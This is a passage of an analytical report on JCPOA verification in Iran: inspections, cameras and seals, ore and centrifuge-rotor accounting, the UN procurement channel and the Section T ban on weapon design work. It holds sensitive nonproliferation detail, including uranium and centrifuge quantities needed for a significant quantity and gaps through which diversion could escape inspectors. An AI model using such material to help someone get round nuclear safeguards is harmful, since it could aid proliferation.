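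Critics of the deal objected to Iran keeping its surplus centrifuges. Before the deal was final, a task force of JINSA, a Washington policy institute, called for Iran to destroy the surplus equipment, or at least for the agency to control it at a remote site. The Tower reported a warning from David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, that Iran could reinstall the centrifuges and return to its original capacity. A seal would have recorded such a move without preventing it. The negotiators did choose to have equipment physically disabled elsewhere. At the pilot plant, Iran took the rotors out of one IR-1 cascade and injected epoxy resin into its pipes, and at Arak it filled the openings of the reactor vessel with concrete. For the thousands of machines in Hall B, the deal relied on inspectors noticing any reinstallation in time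 for governments to respond.

That protection is gone. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Iran was not letting the agency visit Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan as of June 2026, so inspectors could not check what was left in the hall.

### Daily access and offices on site

Paragraph 71 allowed inspectors to enter the relevant buildings at Natanz daily on request, including all parts of both enrichment plants. Paragraph 51 gave them the same right at Fordow. Inspectors can notice a pipe that no camera faces. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect dust, in which a laboratory can find uranium particles and measure their enrichment level.

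Although the deal banned uranium from Fordow, the plant still contained traces from earlier enrichment. Paragraph 51 therefore had the agency establish a baseline for these traces, so that inspectors who found particles could more easily tell whether they came from old or new work.

Under paragraph 67, Iran agreed to accept more inspectors, issue long-term visas and provide working space at the nuclear sites. The deal did not mention a field office in Iran, though the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a US think tank, had speculated that the agency might open one. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that six to twelve agency staff were in the country on any given day, some of them based in a small workspace at Natanz.

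Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said his inspectors were "on the ground 24/7" in World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA*. This meant the agency always had people in Iran, and at night it relied mostly on cameras and seals for monitoring.

### Which data left Iran

Paragraph 67 required Iran to help the agency collect measurements automatically and send them to its workspace "in individual nuclear sites". *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the deal, explains that the equipment could therefore send data to inspectors at the site but not directly to Vienna, as equipment in some other countries can.

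The wording of Annex I supports the reading that data was transmitted only to inspectors at Natanz. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) refers to surveillance systems "transmitting" images and data to the agency, and Rauf includes Iran among the countries from which the agency received unattended data streams. Both descriptions are compatible with this reading, since data sent to inspectors at Natanz is also sent to the agency.

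The agency's preparations for the pandemic also suggest that its cameras were not sending every picture to Vienna as they took it. In February and March 2020, according to a comment below Rauf's article, the agency serviced all its newer cameras in Iran and increased their storage by 500 percent so that they could run for up to four months without a visit. Live transmission of every picture would have made the extra space unnecessary. Judging by these figures, the cameras had previously filled up in about three weeks.

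Readings from the enrichment monitor and electronic seals went to the agency's workspace, while pictures stayed in the cameras until inspectors collected them. The agency regularly sent only physical items out of the country for checking, namely uranium samples, swabs and used metal seals. Encryption could stop Iran from reading or altering the recordings, but the agency still needed access to the building to retrieve them.

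In February 2021, Iran cut off the IAEA's access to data from its enrichment monitors and electronic seals, according to The Independent's *UN atomic watchdog says it hasn't had access to Iran's data*. That September, Iran agreed to let inspectors put new memory cards in the cameras, but they still could not view the recordings, according to DW's *Iran and IAEA agree on surveillance technology* (2021).

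### Scale, cost and findings

In remarks to reporters published by the IAEA, Amano said that by March 2018 inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, and that the agency's inspection work there had doubled since 2013. That is about eight inspectors on an average day, which fits the diplomats' estimate. The agency had also placed about 2,000 seals on material and equipment. Under the Additional Protocol and its other powers, it had visited more than 190 buildings since Implementation Day and made more than 60 complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*.

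Cameras in Iran took hundreds of thousands of pictures a day, about half of all the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide, but Iran had under a tenth of the more than 23,000 seals in use. How often the cameras took pictures probably explains much of the difference. Five cameras taking a picture every second produce 432,000 images a day, while 500 cameras taking one every ten minutes produce 72,000. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how much of the programme the agency could see.

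The agency estimated that verifying the JCPOA and applying the Additional Protocol would cost an extra €9.2 million a year. All safeguards work in Iran cost $17 million in 2018, according to Rauf. The agency's board had authorised the monitoring only "subject to the availability of funds", and in 2016 voluntary contributions covered all the extra work. Monitoring meant to last up to 25 years therefore depended on continued donations. By November 2016 the agency had received €11 million, including money left over from monitoring an earlier interim deal.

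In the first years, the IAEA found that Iran kept to its main limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium. In 2016, however, Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which the Arak reactor would have used. The IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, after inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export, and the shipment left a week later. The stock was right at the limit when Amano raised the matter with Iran later that year. Six days after that, in November, the IAEA measured 130.1 tonnes, and Iran then said it would prepare to send 5 tonnes abroad.

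In August 2016 the agency concluded that Iran had overestimated how much enriched uranium remained in the pipes of a powder plant at Isfahan, and asked for a new calculation. Iran sent another report in February 2017.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Seventh Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, complained that the agency's reports gave "still little detail". The reports on Hall B, for example, give the number of machines withdrawn and state that the rest remained under continuous monitoring, but omit how many were in the hall and what the seals and cameras had recorded.

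When Iran began breaking the deal's limits in July 2019, it left the monitoring in place. For another 19 months, inspectors could document each step as it happened. Governments knew what Iran was doing at its declared plants but could not agree on how to make it stop.

### The problem of hidden plants

All this equipment was at sites Iran had declared. Critics of the deal argued that a government intent on a bomb would work at an undeclared site, and even supporters accepted that such a site would be harder to monitor because inspectors would first have to find it. Thomas Shea, a retired agency official, told Physics Today that verifying what a state has declared is "a much easier job" than discovering what it has left out. *Inspections and Monitoring* says that Western intelligence agencies, not inspectors, first detected both Natanz and Fordow, and that the agency might not be able to confirm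 that Iran had declared all its centrifuges.

The chapter's case for watching the declared plants rests on what a cheater would have to do without them. If Iran could not divert uranium from Natanz without a high risk of being caught, it would need a secret source of uranium, a secret conversion plant and a secret enrichment plant, as well as workshops to make the metal and the weapon parts. Every step "provides opportunities for detection", as Shea put it in Shea and Laub, *How Will Iran Nuclear Inspections Work?*

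If the hidden enrichment plant started from natural uranium instead of gas that Natanz had already enriched to 3.67 percent, it would also need nearly four times the capacity to produce the same amount of 90 percent uranium in the same time.

More secret sites also mean more chances of discovery. If, as a hypothetical example, four sites each had a 30 percent chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being found would be 76 percent. But a state that hid one site well would probably hide the rest well too, which would lower the combined chance.

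The argument is weakest for work that needs no uranium, such as spinning a new type of centrifuge empty or testing explosives. It also depends on Iran being unable to take ore or centrifuge parts unnoticed from its declared mines and workshops, because either would give a secret programme a head start.

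## Monitoring uranium ore and centrifuge parts

A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and Iran already produced both at declared sites. The easiest way to supply such a plant would have been to divert ore concentrate from a declared mill and rotors from a declared workshop. Ordinary safeguards do not closely track either, so the JCPOA gave inspectors the right to monitor Iran's ore concentrate for 25 years and its rotor tubes and bellows for 20.

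Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, thought Iran was more likely to cheat through a separate, secret supply chain than at its inspected plants. Those plants were small, so diverting enough material from them unnoticed would take "many years, if not decades". Countries that had sought the bomb earlier had also mostly avoided using inspected facilities for it.

### What a secret plant would need

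The table shows how the amount of uranium and the number of centrifuges needed to produce one significant quantity, here 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, depend on the starting material. It uses Iran Watch's estimate that an IR-1 centrifuge in a cascade does about 0.8 separative work units a year. As before, the tails are 0.3 percent for natural uranium and 0.7 percent for enriched gas.

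| Starting material | Uranium needed | IR-1 centrifuges running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | about 6,700 |
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | 840 kg | about 1,800 |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 42 kg | about 140 |

The stock of 3.67 percent uranium that the JCPOA allowed was only about a quarter of the amount listed in the second row. A secret plant would therefore also have needed several tonnes of natural uranium, and it would have needed thousands of IR-1s to finish within a year. More advanced centrifuges would have reduced the number of machines needed but not the amount of uranium.

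This changed in 2021, when Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Starting from that material, about 140 IR-1 centrifuges, fewer than in a single cascade at Natanz, could in theory produce a significant quantity in a year without any more ore. From then on, a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges mattered much more than a reliable record of its ore.

### Following the ore concentrate

Mills crush uranium ore and treat it with chemicals to produce ore concentrate, which in Iran goes to the conversion plant at Isfahan. Full accounting under the safeguards agreement starts only when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or making fuel, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*. Ore concentrate is not that pure, so under ordinary safeguards a truck could leave a mill with several tonnes of it without inspectors having any record of the load.

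The Additional Protocol only partly closes this gap. A state has to declare where its mines and mills are, whether they are operating and how much they can produce, along with the country's total annual production. It does not have to keep detailed accounts of the material for inspectors.

The JCPOA went further. Paragraph 69 of Annex I, in the text published by the EEAS, required Iran to give the agency all the information needed to verify how much concentrate Iran produced and had in stock. Paragraph 68 let the agency use measures including seals and cameras to check that all the concentrate went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or to any other that Iran might build later. Both paragraphs also covered concentrate "obtained from any other source", so Iran could not avoid monitoring by importing it.

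Because the rules covered all concentrate, inspectors could check the figures against each other:

closing stock = opening stock + production + purchases − deliveries to Isfahan

Suppose a mill starts the year with concentrate containing 10 tonnes of uranium, produces another 40 and delivers 35 to Isfahan. It should have 15 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 9, the missing 6 tonnes are almost enough for one significant quantity.

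This check works only if the production figure is right. If the mill produced 46 tonnes, reported 40 and sent the other 6 to a secret plant, inspectors would still find the expected 15 tonnes in the store. They therefore need a separate estimate of production, such as one based on the amount of ore the mill processed. For example, 100,000 tonnes of ore that is 0.05 percent uranium contains 50 tonnes of uranium, and a mill that recovers 80 percent of it produces 40 tonnes.

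Such an estimate is rough. If the uranium content of the ore were a tenth higher than the operator said, the mill would produce an extra 4 tonnes. Cameras where workers fill and seal the drums would make this surplus much harder to hide. The agency has not published how it combined such checks.

Once the concentrate reached Isfahan and became UF6, ordinary safeguards applied in full. Neither the JCPOA nor the safeguards agreement limited how much natural UF6 Iran could make. Chin and Lincy (2017) point out in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* that Iran already had 550 tons on Implementation Day and could keep adding to it. That stock held enough natural uranium for more than 50 significant quantities, and about 1.6 percent of it would have been enough for one. Iran therefore did not need new ore for a bomb if it could remove UF6 from Isfahan unnoticed. The ore measures could not prevent such a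 diversion, so inspectors had to rely on weighing, sampling and sealing the UF6 cylinders.

### Why rotors and bellows

Annex I gives no reason for singling out rotor tubes and bellows from the many parts of a centrifuge, but the engineering suggests one. The rotor does the enriching, and it is hard to make because it spins so fast. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube is

σ = ρ · v²

where ρ is the density of the material and v is the speed of the wall. At 330 metres per second, roughly the speed of an IR-1, the stress in an aluminium tube is about 305 megapascals. A strong alloy such as aluminium 7075, which Iran used for the IR-1, can withstand that. Ordinary steel is nearly three times as dense, so the stress would be about 850 megapascals and the tube would burst. Carbon fibre is lighter than aluminium and can be much stronger, which allows a rotor to spin faster and enrich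 more uranium.

At certain speeds a long centrifuge rotor starts to bend, and the vibration can destroy it before it reaches its working speed. Bellows act as flexible joints that let the rotor pass through those speeds safely. In the IR-1, they are made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, and join four 40 cm aluminium tubes into a rotor assembly that is reportedly 180 cm long.

Casings, pumps, valves and frequency inverters are easier to make than rotors or have many other industrial uses. A rule requiring Iran to declare every pump in the country would have been impossible to enforce. Rotors have hardly any other use, and every centrifuge needs one, so a complete count of rotors gives the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could have.

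The deal's production limits also show how important the rotor was. After eight years, Iran could start building up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but it had to leave out the rotors until the end of the tenth year. By then, it could have had 800 advanced centrifuges in monitored storage, unable to enrich uranium without rotors.

New centrifuge rotors contain no uranium, so a state under ordinary safeguards can make thousands of them without reporting them, as long as it does not use them to enrich uranium. Under the Additional Protocol, the state must declare where it manufactures centrifuges and on what scale, but it does not have to let inspectors count the parts.

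### Counting the parts and watching the machines

Paragraph 80 required Iran to report every change to its inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, and allowed inspectors to number the parts, seal them and monitor them with cameras. According to the IAEA, by 16 January 2016 Iran had supplied the initial list, allowed the agency to verify it, and declared all the places and equipment it used to make these parts.

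The list must have been long, because the 18,000 to 20,000 IR-1s that Iran had before the deal, with four tubes in each, would have contained 72,000 to 80,000 tubes. Numbering the parts let an inspector identify which one was missing and where Iran had last reported it. Numbering also made it harder to replace a good rotor with a broken one, which would leave the total unchanged.

An inventory covers only the parts that a workshop reports, so the agency also monitored the equipment that made them. Paragraph 80 names three kinds:

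- Flow-forming machines use rollers to press a short, thick metal cylinder against a core until it becomes a longer tube with a thin wall.
- Filament-winding machines wrap resin-coated carbon fibre around a core, where it hardens into a tube.
- Mandrels are the cores. They set the inner diameter of the tube, and so help to show which type of centrifuge it is for.

If cameras showed 60 rotor tubes coming off a machine and Iran reported 50, inspectors could ask what had happened to the other ten. Iran might reply that they had failed quality checks, which would be plausible because the tubes are hard to make. Inspectors would then need to see the ten rejected tubes, since Iran could otherwise take good tubes away and report them as scrap.

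Iran could make centrifuge components only for activities the deal allowed. This rule was simple for the IR-1, because Iran had more than enough in storage and was not allowed to make new ones. For advanced types, Iran could make rotors for a small research programme, so inspectors had to check that it did not make too many. Findlay (2024), in *Iran and Nuclear Verification*, notes that a complete ban is generally much easier to verify than a limit on work that continues.

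### What inspectors found before February 2021

On 24 September 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran had started making rotor tubes with some carbon fibre that was not under continuous surveillance, as it reported two days later. The agency was still monitoring the manufacturing process. FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) lists the use of this fibre as a violation of both the JCPOA and a Joint Commission decision of 14 January 2016 on how Iran was to manufacture rotor tubes. The Joint Commission was the body of JCPOA participants that settled disputes.

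Inspectors could still count the rotor tubes as Iran made them, but they had lost a way of checking that count. If a workshop receives 100 kg of monitored fibre and each tube takes 1 kg, for example, 20 kg should remain after it has made 80 tubes. If less remains, someone may have used the fibre to make tubes elsewhere. Inspectors cannot do this calculation when Iran brings in fibre they have not recorded. The finding does not show that Iran was making rotor tubes at a second site, but such a site would have been harder to detect.

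The practice continued for at least 16 months. The IAEA observed it again on 20 October 2020, according to its report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), and reported observing it on 15 February 2021 as well. Iran was also using its declared machines to make rotors and bellows for more centrifuges than the deal allowed. In February 2021, for instance, it was enriching uranium in one cascade of 119 IR-4s and another of 133 IR-6s at the pilot plant. The deal allowed a cascade of no more than ten IR-4s, and Iran was not supposed to start testing as many as 30 IR-6s until the middle of 2024.

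All declared rotor tubes, bellows and rotor assemblies were still under continuous monitoring in February 2021, including those Iran had made since 2016. The IAEA also verified that Iran had made no IR-1 centrifuges to replace failed ones. In January 2021, it recorded that Iran had begun making metal bellows for the IR-6 and planned to reinforce them with carbon fibre. Such monitoring could alert governments to a new design before Iran installed it in a cascade.

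There is less public evidence about the ore. In February 2021 the agency said Iran was still letting it monitor the transfer of all concentrate to Isfahan and giving it the information needed to verify production and stocks. It reported no shortfall, but did not say how much concentrate Iran had produced or how many rotors were in the inventory. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* criticises such omissions, as Albright and Stricker did.

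The measures Iran stopped on 23 February 2021 included those for both ore and centrifuges. Later that year, the IAEA (2021) pressed Iran to let it replace the cameras at a workshop in Karaj before rotor production resumed there. In January 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would make rotors at a new location in Isfahan. According to the IAEA (2025), the records of ore concentrate and centrifuges can no longer be restored.

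### Gaps in the scheme

The inventory began with Iran's own declaration, made after Iran had been working on enrichment for about three decades. Findlay recounts that in 2003 Iran admitted to the agency that its programme had started 18 years earlier. If Iran had hidden a few hundred rotors before 2016, inspectors could not have discovered this from the numbers on the declared ones. They could compare the list with records of how much metal Iran had bought and how many parts it had scrapped, but most of those records would also come from Iran. The same problem applied to any ore concentrate Iran had produced earlier and never declared.

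Even an incomplete inventory made hidden rotors riskier to keep. Iran had to declare every rotor under the JCPOA, so an unlisted one would be evidence of a breach wherever it was found, whereas under ordinary safeguards a crate of new rotors in a warehouse would not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors could also compare information from intelligence agencies with the list, which made that information more useful. *Inspections and Monitoring* describes inspectors and intelligence agencies as working "in tandem", each helping the other decide where to look.

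Iran could also have obtained parts from abroad. It had to add foreign parts to the inventory and get approval through a UN channel for legal purchases of nuclear equipment. Smugglers would ignore both rules, and *Inspections and Monitoring* acknowledges that Iran might buy equipment and materials on the black market. Hibbs and Persbo argue, however, that Iran's duty to supply information on its purchases would make a secret programme riskier. Because Iran had to declare its legitimate purchases, it would find it harder to explain an undeclared shipment of suitable carbon fibre as an ordinary order for the nuclear programme.

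The hardest gap to close was that Iran did not have to declare every machine that could make centrifuge parts. Paragraph 80 applied only to equipment that Iran used to make rotor tubes or bellows. Iran's ballistic missile programme also used flow-forming and filament-winding machines, as well as maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and high-quality carbon fibre. A machine at a missile factory was therefore outside the scheme until Iran used it to make one of these parts, and inspectors would not be there to see it. *Inspections and Monitoring* accepts that Iran could secretly divert such equipment and materials to centrifuge production.

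Extending the rule to every suitable machine would have brought inspectors into missile factories, although Annex I states that requests for access under the deal must not aim to interfere with Iran's military activities. A small rotor workshop would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because inspectors' most sensitive method is to look for traces of uranium, and a workshop that only makes rotors leaves none. Hibbs and Persbo acknowledge that Iran might remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges from a site and leave nothing for inspectors to find, although intelligence agencies might notice the rush to clear it.

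*Inspections and Monitoring* defends the monitoring on the grounds that making the nuclear material is the hardest part of building a bomb and the part inspectors are most likely to detect. Rotors from a missile factory would be useless without uranium. If Iran took the uranium from a declared site, the ore records or the accounts at Isfahan could reveal the loss. Processing undeclared uranium would leave traces. Hibbs and Persbo expected sampling to detect uranium "with high confidence" if Iran had handled it in any quantity, provided the agency knew precisely where to look.

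## The UN channel for approving Iran's nuclear imports

Iran built its own centrifuges, but it had bought some of the materials and equipment abroad. Under the JCPOA, a state that wanted to sell Iran anything on either of two international control lists needed the Security Council's approval for each sale. This procurement channel opened in January 2016 and handled 52 proposals, the last in the first half of 2021. It closed in the autumn of 2025.

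The import rules were binding, unlike the extra monitoring at Natanz. The UN Security Council required all states to follow them, including states with no part in the deal.

### What needed approval

The nuclear list covers items made specially for nuclear work, such as uranium, reactors and centrifuge parts. The dual-use list covers goods that ordinary industry also uses, such as precision machine tools and strong carbon fibre. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, maintains both lists, and the IAEA publishes them.

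States also needed approval to provide related training, financing or services, or to let Iran invest in a uranium mine abroad. Items on neither list also needed approval if the exporting state judged that they could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work that the deal did not allow.

States could supply equipment for light-water reactors, the type at Iran's Bushehr power station, without approval, as long as they notified the Council. Similar exemptions covered the isotope work at Fordow, the rebuilding of the Arak reactor and the export of surplus enriched uranium.

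The rules were less clear for military buyers. The resolution required approval for everything on the dual-use list, but under the JCPOA the Joint Commission was to review only dual-use goods meant for nuclear or other civilian purposes. A missile factory that wanted a listed machine tool would therefore have needed the Council's permission, though it was unclear who would review the request.

The lists also fell out of date. The Council adopted new versions in August 2017. The IAEA later published newer ones, but a Council member put that update on hold in November 2019, according to the *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019). The facilitator was an ambassador whom the Council chose each year to oversee the resolution. In 2024, the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) still cited the 2017 lists.

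### One application from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a car-parts factory in Iran. Its government would send a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal had to describe the machine, give contact details for the seller and the buyer, and say where in Iran the machine would go and what it was for. An end-use certificate, signed by the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran or another Iranian authority, confirmed the location and use. The export licence number, contract date and transport details could follow later, but the seller could not ship the machine without them.

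The facilitator passed the proposal to the Joint Commission, where a Procurement Working Group reviewed it. The six powers and Iran each had a seat, so Iran took part in decisions on its own imports. An EU official coordinated the group but had no role in its decisions. If the item was for nuclear use, the IAEA also received the proposal.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Each member of the working group approves or rejects | 20 working days, or 30 if a member asks for more time |
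| After an objection, at least two members may refer the proposal to the Joint Commission | 5 working days |
| The Joint Commission decides by consensus | 10 working days |
| The Council receives the recommendation | 35 working days from the start, or 45 after a referral |
| The Council can reject the recommendation | 5 working days |

If no member objected within 30 working days, the group recommended approval, even if some members had not replied. A single objection was enough to stop a sale, because a referral to the Joint Commission could succeed only if the objecting state changed its mind.

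A recommendation took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution against it, which required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. After the United States left the working group in May 2018, it could no longer block a sale by objecting. It would have needed a Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

The whole procedure could take 40 working days, or about eight weeks, and a referral could add another two weeks. *Second six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) records that two proposals for dual-use goods reached the Council on 6 October 2016 and were approved on 17 November. A proposal for an item on the nuclear list took from 15 November to 28 December. The public reports do not identify the goods because proposals were confidential.

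Goods sent to Iran temporarily also had to go through the channel. When a state asked about such exports in 2016, the Joint Commission replied that they needed the same procedure, including an end-use certificate, but offered to speed up the review for goods going to exhibitions.

### Who checked how Iran used the goods

Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it planned to use imported items from the nuclear list. For dual-use items, Iran had to let the exporting state check how they were used, and the Joint Commission could provide experts to help. Exporters also had to notify the Security Council and the IAEA within ten days of supplying a listed item. These notices gave the IAEA a record of legal deliveries to compare with what its inspectors found in Iran.

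The division of labour kept nuclear inspectors out of ordinary factories. But it left the dual-use checks to governments whose companies had profited from the sale, and some of those governments may have had few specialists to send. If the car-parts factory passed its machine tool to a secret rotor workshop a year after delivery, the exporting state would discover this only if it went back to look. The facilitators' reports count proposals and notifications but do not show how often governments made end-use checks.

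### The record

The first proposal arrived on 26 April 2016, more than three months after the channel opened, and the state that submitted it withdrew it on 1 June (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016, *Six-month report of the Facilitator*). The table draws on this report and those of later Facilitators. Each row includes decisions on proposals carried over from the previous period, and the rows for 2017 to 2019 end in mid-December.

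| Period | Submitted | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 2018 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 to June 2021 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| July 2021 to December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 |

The Council approved 88 percent of the 42 proposals that reached a decision. That rate may make the process look easier than it was, because a government that expected an objection could withdraw its proposal before the group refused it.

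Only five states ever submitted a proposal. According to a UN Security Council presentation (2017), 15 of the first 18 proposals came from the UN's Eastern European group, which includes Russia. In June 2017, Cardi (2017) told the Council in *Report of the Facilitator for the implementation of Resolution 2231* that the number of proposals reflected "growing confidence" in the channel. Proposals increased that year, but they came from very few countries.

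The working group kept meeting after the proposals stopped. It had met 49 times by December 2019 (UN Security Council, 2019) and 99 times by May 2025 (UN Security Council, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2025). In the roughly 50 meetings between those dates, it received only eight new proposals. The 2025 report describes the channel as "ready to receive and consider proposals", with none under review.

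### Why so few states used it

The procedure was slow for a commercial sale. It took an average of just under 49 calendar days in December 2017 (Cardi, 2017, *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator*) and 50 days two years later. Because the wait hardly changed, it does not explain why states submitted 18 proposals in 2018 and two in 2019. The delay may still have discouraged companies from applying.

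Fear of US sanctions fits the timing better. A company that traded with Iran risked losing access to American banks and customers, even if the Security Council had approved the sale. Three states submitted 13 proposals in the half-year to June 2018 (UN Security Council, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2018). The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in May and reimposed sanctions in August and November (van Oosterom, *Sixth six-month report of the Facilitator*, 2018). In the second half of the year, one state submitted all five new proposals. There were two in the first half of 2019 and none in the second.

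However, states submitted seven proposals in 2020, while the sanctions were still in force. All three new proposals that the working group reviewed in the second half of that year came from a single state, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2020). Sanctions may therefore have driven away most suppliers, except one or two that had little to lose in the American market. The report expresses regret over the sanctions but does not attribute the fall in proposals to them.

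Exempt trade also continued. In the first half of 2023, when nobody was submitting proposals, the Council received ten notifications of light-water reactor equipment and technology (UN Security Council, 2023). The supplier was probably Russia, which built Bushehr. US sanctions evidently did not stop all nuclear trade with Iran.

Low demand plausibly explains how little the channel was used for goods on the nuclear list. The deal kept Iran's enrichment programme small and left it with thousands of spare centrifuges, so it had little need for nuclear imports. But the dual-use rules also applied to Iran's civilian industry, which could have used many of the listed goods in factories, refineries and laboratories. Eighteen proposals in the busiest year is a small number for a country of more than 80 million people. Either Iranian companies managed without such goods, foreign suppliers stayed away,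 or some of the trade bypassed the channel.

The lack of any proposals after June 2021 is harder to explain. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent and had stopped the extra monitoring, so exporters may have expected Britain, France or Germany to object. But the Council had not refused any of the previous eight proposals, even though Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since July 2019.

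### Purchases outside the channel

The channel was meant to control legal purchases and to make secret ones easier to recognise. If customs officers found listed carbon fibre on a ship bound for Iran, they only had to check whether the Council had approved the sale. An unapproved shipment broke the rules whatever its purpose. Without the channel, the officers would have had to show that the fibre was for a secret centrifuge workshop, and the buyer could have replied that it was for fishing rods. The resolution called on states to inspect suspicious cargo on their territory and required them to act against forbidden shipments.

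The channel made violations easier to prove but not necessarily easier to find. A smuggler could mislabel the goods, send them through a third country or choose a grade just below the control threshold. If Iran made the goods itself, there was no import to detect. The number of approved sales does not show how much smuggling took place, because a buyer who wanted to avoid attention would not apply.

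There were public allegations that Iran bypassed the channel, but the evidence was thin. In July 2016 Albright and Stricker reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation had recently tried to buy tons of controlled carbon fibre abroad, far more than its permitted centrifuge work required. They said the supplier and its government refused, but they did not name the country. Their account suggests that Iran was looking for material for future centrifuges, but it does not show that any fibre reached Iran outside the channel.

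Germany's domestic intelligence service said in its annual report for 2015 that Iran was still making many attempts to buy sensitive goods in Germany, particularly for nuclear technology. Those attempts came before the channel opened, when the older UN bans applied. The service's report for 2016 described far fewer nuclear-related attempts, and the service could not show that any of them had violated the deal.

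The UN's reports contain little on the subject. Cardi's report on the second half of 2016 says the facilitator received no information about alleged actions inconsistent with the resolution, though it discusses two earlier reports of arms shipments. The accusations that van Oosterom and Pecsteen de Buytswerve describe in detail are about missiles and weapons, which other parts of the resolution covered.

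In 2019 the IAEA found unmonitored carbon fibre in Iran's rotor production. If this was listed fibre that Iran had bought abroad after January 2016 without approval, the sale violated the import rules. But Iran could also have made the fibre itself or bought it earlier, so the finding does not establish a violation. Only the Council's members could check whether they had approved such a sale, because the proposals were secret.

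### How the channel ended

The channel closed in the autumn of 2025, but governments disagree about the legal reason and the exact date. Britain, France and Germany say it ended on 27 September, when snapback restored the earlier UN resolutions and terminated the paragraphs that had created the channel. Iran, Russia and China regard the snapback as invalid, so on their reading the channel lasted until Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October.

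The three-week difference matters less than which rules now apply. If snapback was valid, the older bans on selling Iran equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work are in force again. The exemptions for the Fordow isotope project, the Arak reactor and the export of surplus enriched uranium still apply, but the Joint Commission no longer reviews other sales. If Resolution 2231 expired instead, the UN places no special restrictions on nuclear exports to Iran, and each exporting country applies its own controls. Russia can therefore treat a shipment of centrifuge-grade carbon fibre to Iran as lawful trade even if a Western government intercepts it as a violation of UN sanctions.

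## The ban on weapon design work and access to undeclared sites

Besides enriched uranium, a country that wants a bomb needs a design that works. Section T of Annex I, which consists of paragraph 82 alone, banned Iran from activities that could contribute to one, and the ban had no end date. It covered four kinds of work:

- Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices.
- Multi-point detonation systems, which set off an explosive charge at many points at once. An implosion bomb uses such a charge to squeeze its nuclear core.
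- Explosive diagnostics, meaning very fast cameras and X-ray machines that record what happens inside an explosion.
- Explosively driven neutron sources, which release neutrons to start the chain reaction, and the special materials for making them.

The Joint Commission could approve detonation systems and diagnostics for non-nuclear purposes, "subject to monitoring". Section T's other two bans had no exceptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade Iran to make nuclear weapons. *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017) argues that the treaty left a loophole for some development work, and that Section T closed it.

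### Why design work is hard to monitor

Most weapon design work needs no uranium, so inspectors have none to weigh and may find no particles when they wipe surfaces. Simulations run on ordinary computers. Fast cameras and X-ray machines are also useful for developing conventional weapons, and oil exploration laboratories use multi-point detonation systems, as Blanc (2017) points out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*.

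Section T also gave inspectors no list to check. Iran had to declare every rotor tube, but not its fast cameras or explosives laboratories. If inspectors came across an X-ray machine at an explosives laboratory, they could ask whether the Joint Commission had approved it. Iran could reply that it needed no approval because the machine was not "suitable for the development of a nuclear explosive device", and Annex I contained no technical specifications to settle the argument.

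One advantage of a broad ban is that evidence of unapproved Section T work would be a breach in itself, so governments would not have to prove what Iran intended to do with the results. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, a commentary by a supporter of the deal, contrasts this work with centrifuge research, some of which the deal allowed.

### The dispute of 2017

In September 2017 a reporter asked Amano, then the agency's director general, whether his inspectors could verify Section T. "Our tools are limited," he replied, according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). He said Iran had promised in other sections to submit declarations, put its activities under safeguards or give inspectors access, but he saw no such promise in Section T.

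Russia went further and argued that the agency had no authority over Section T, because the section does not mention the agency. Blanc attributes this position to Russia's long-standing worry that the agency would expand its role into disarmament. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, accused Russia of trying to "shield Iran" from inspections, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia Trying To 'Shield Iran' From Some Nuclear Inspections* (2017). In her statement, which appears in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017), she said the deal could have meaning only if the parties shared an understanding of its terms.

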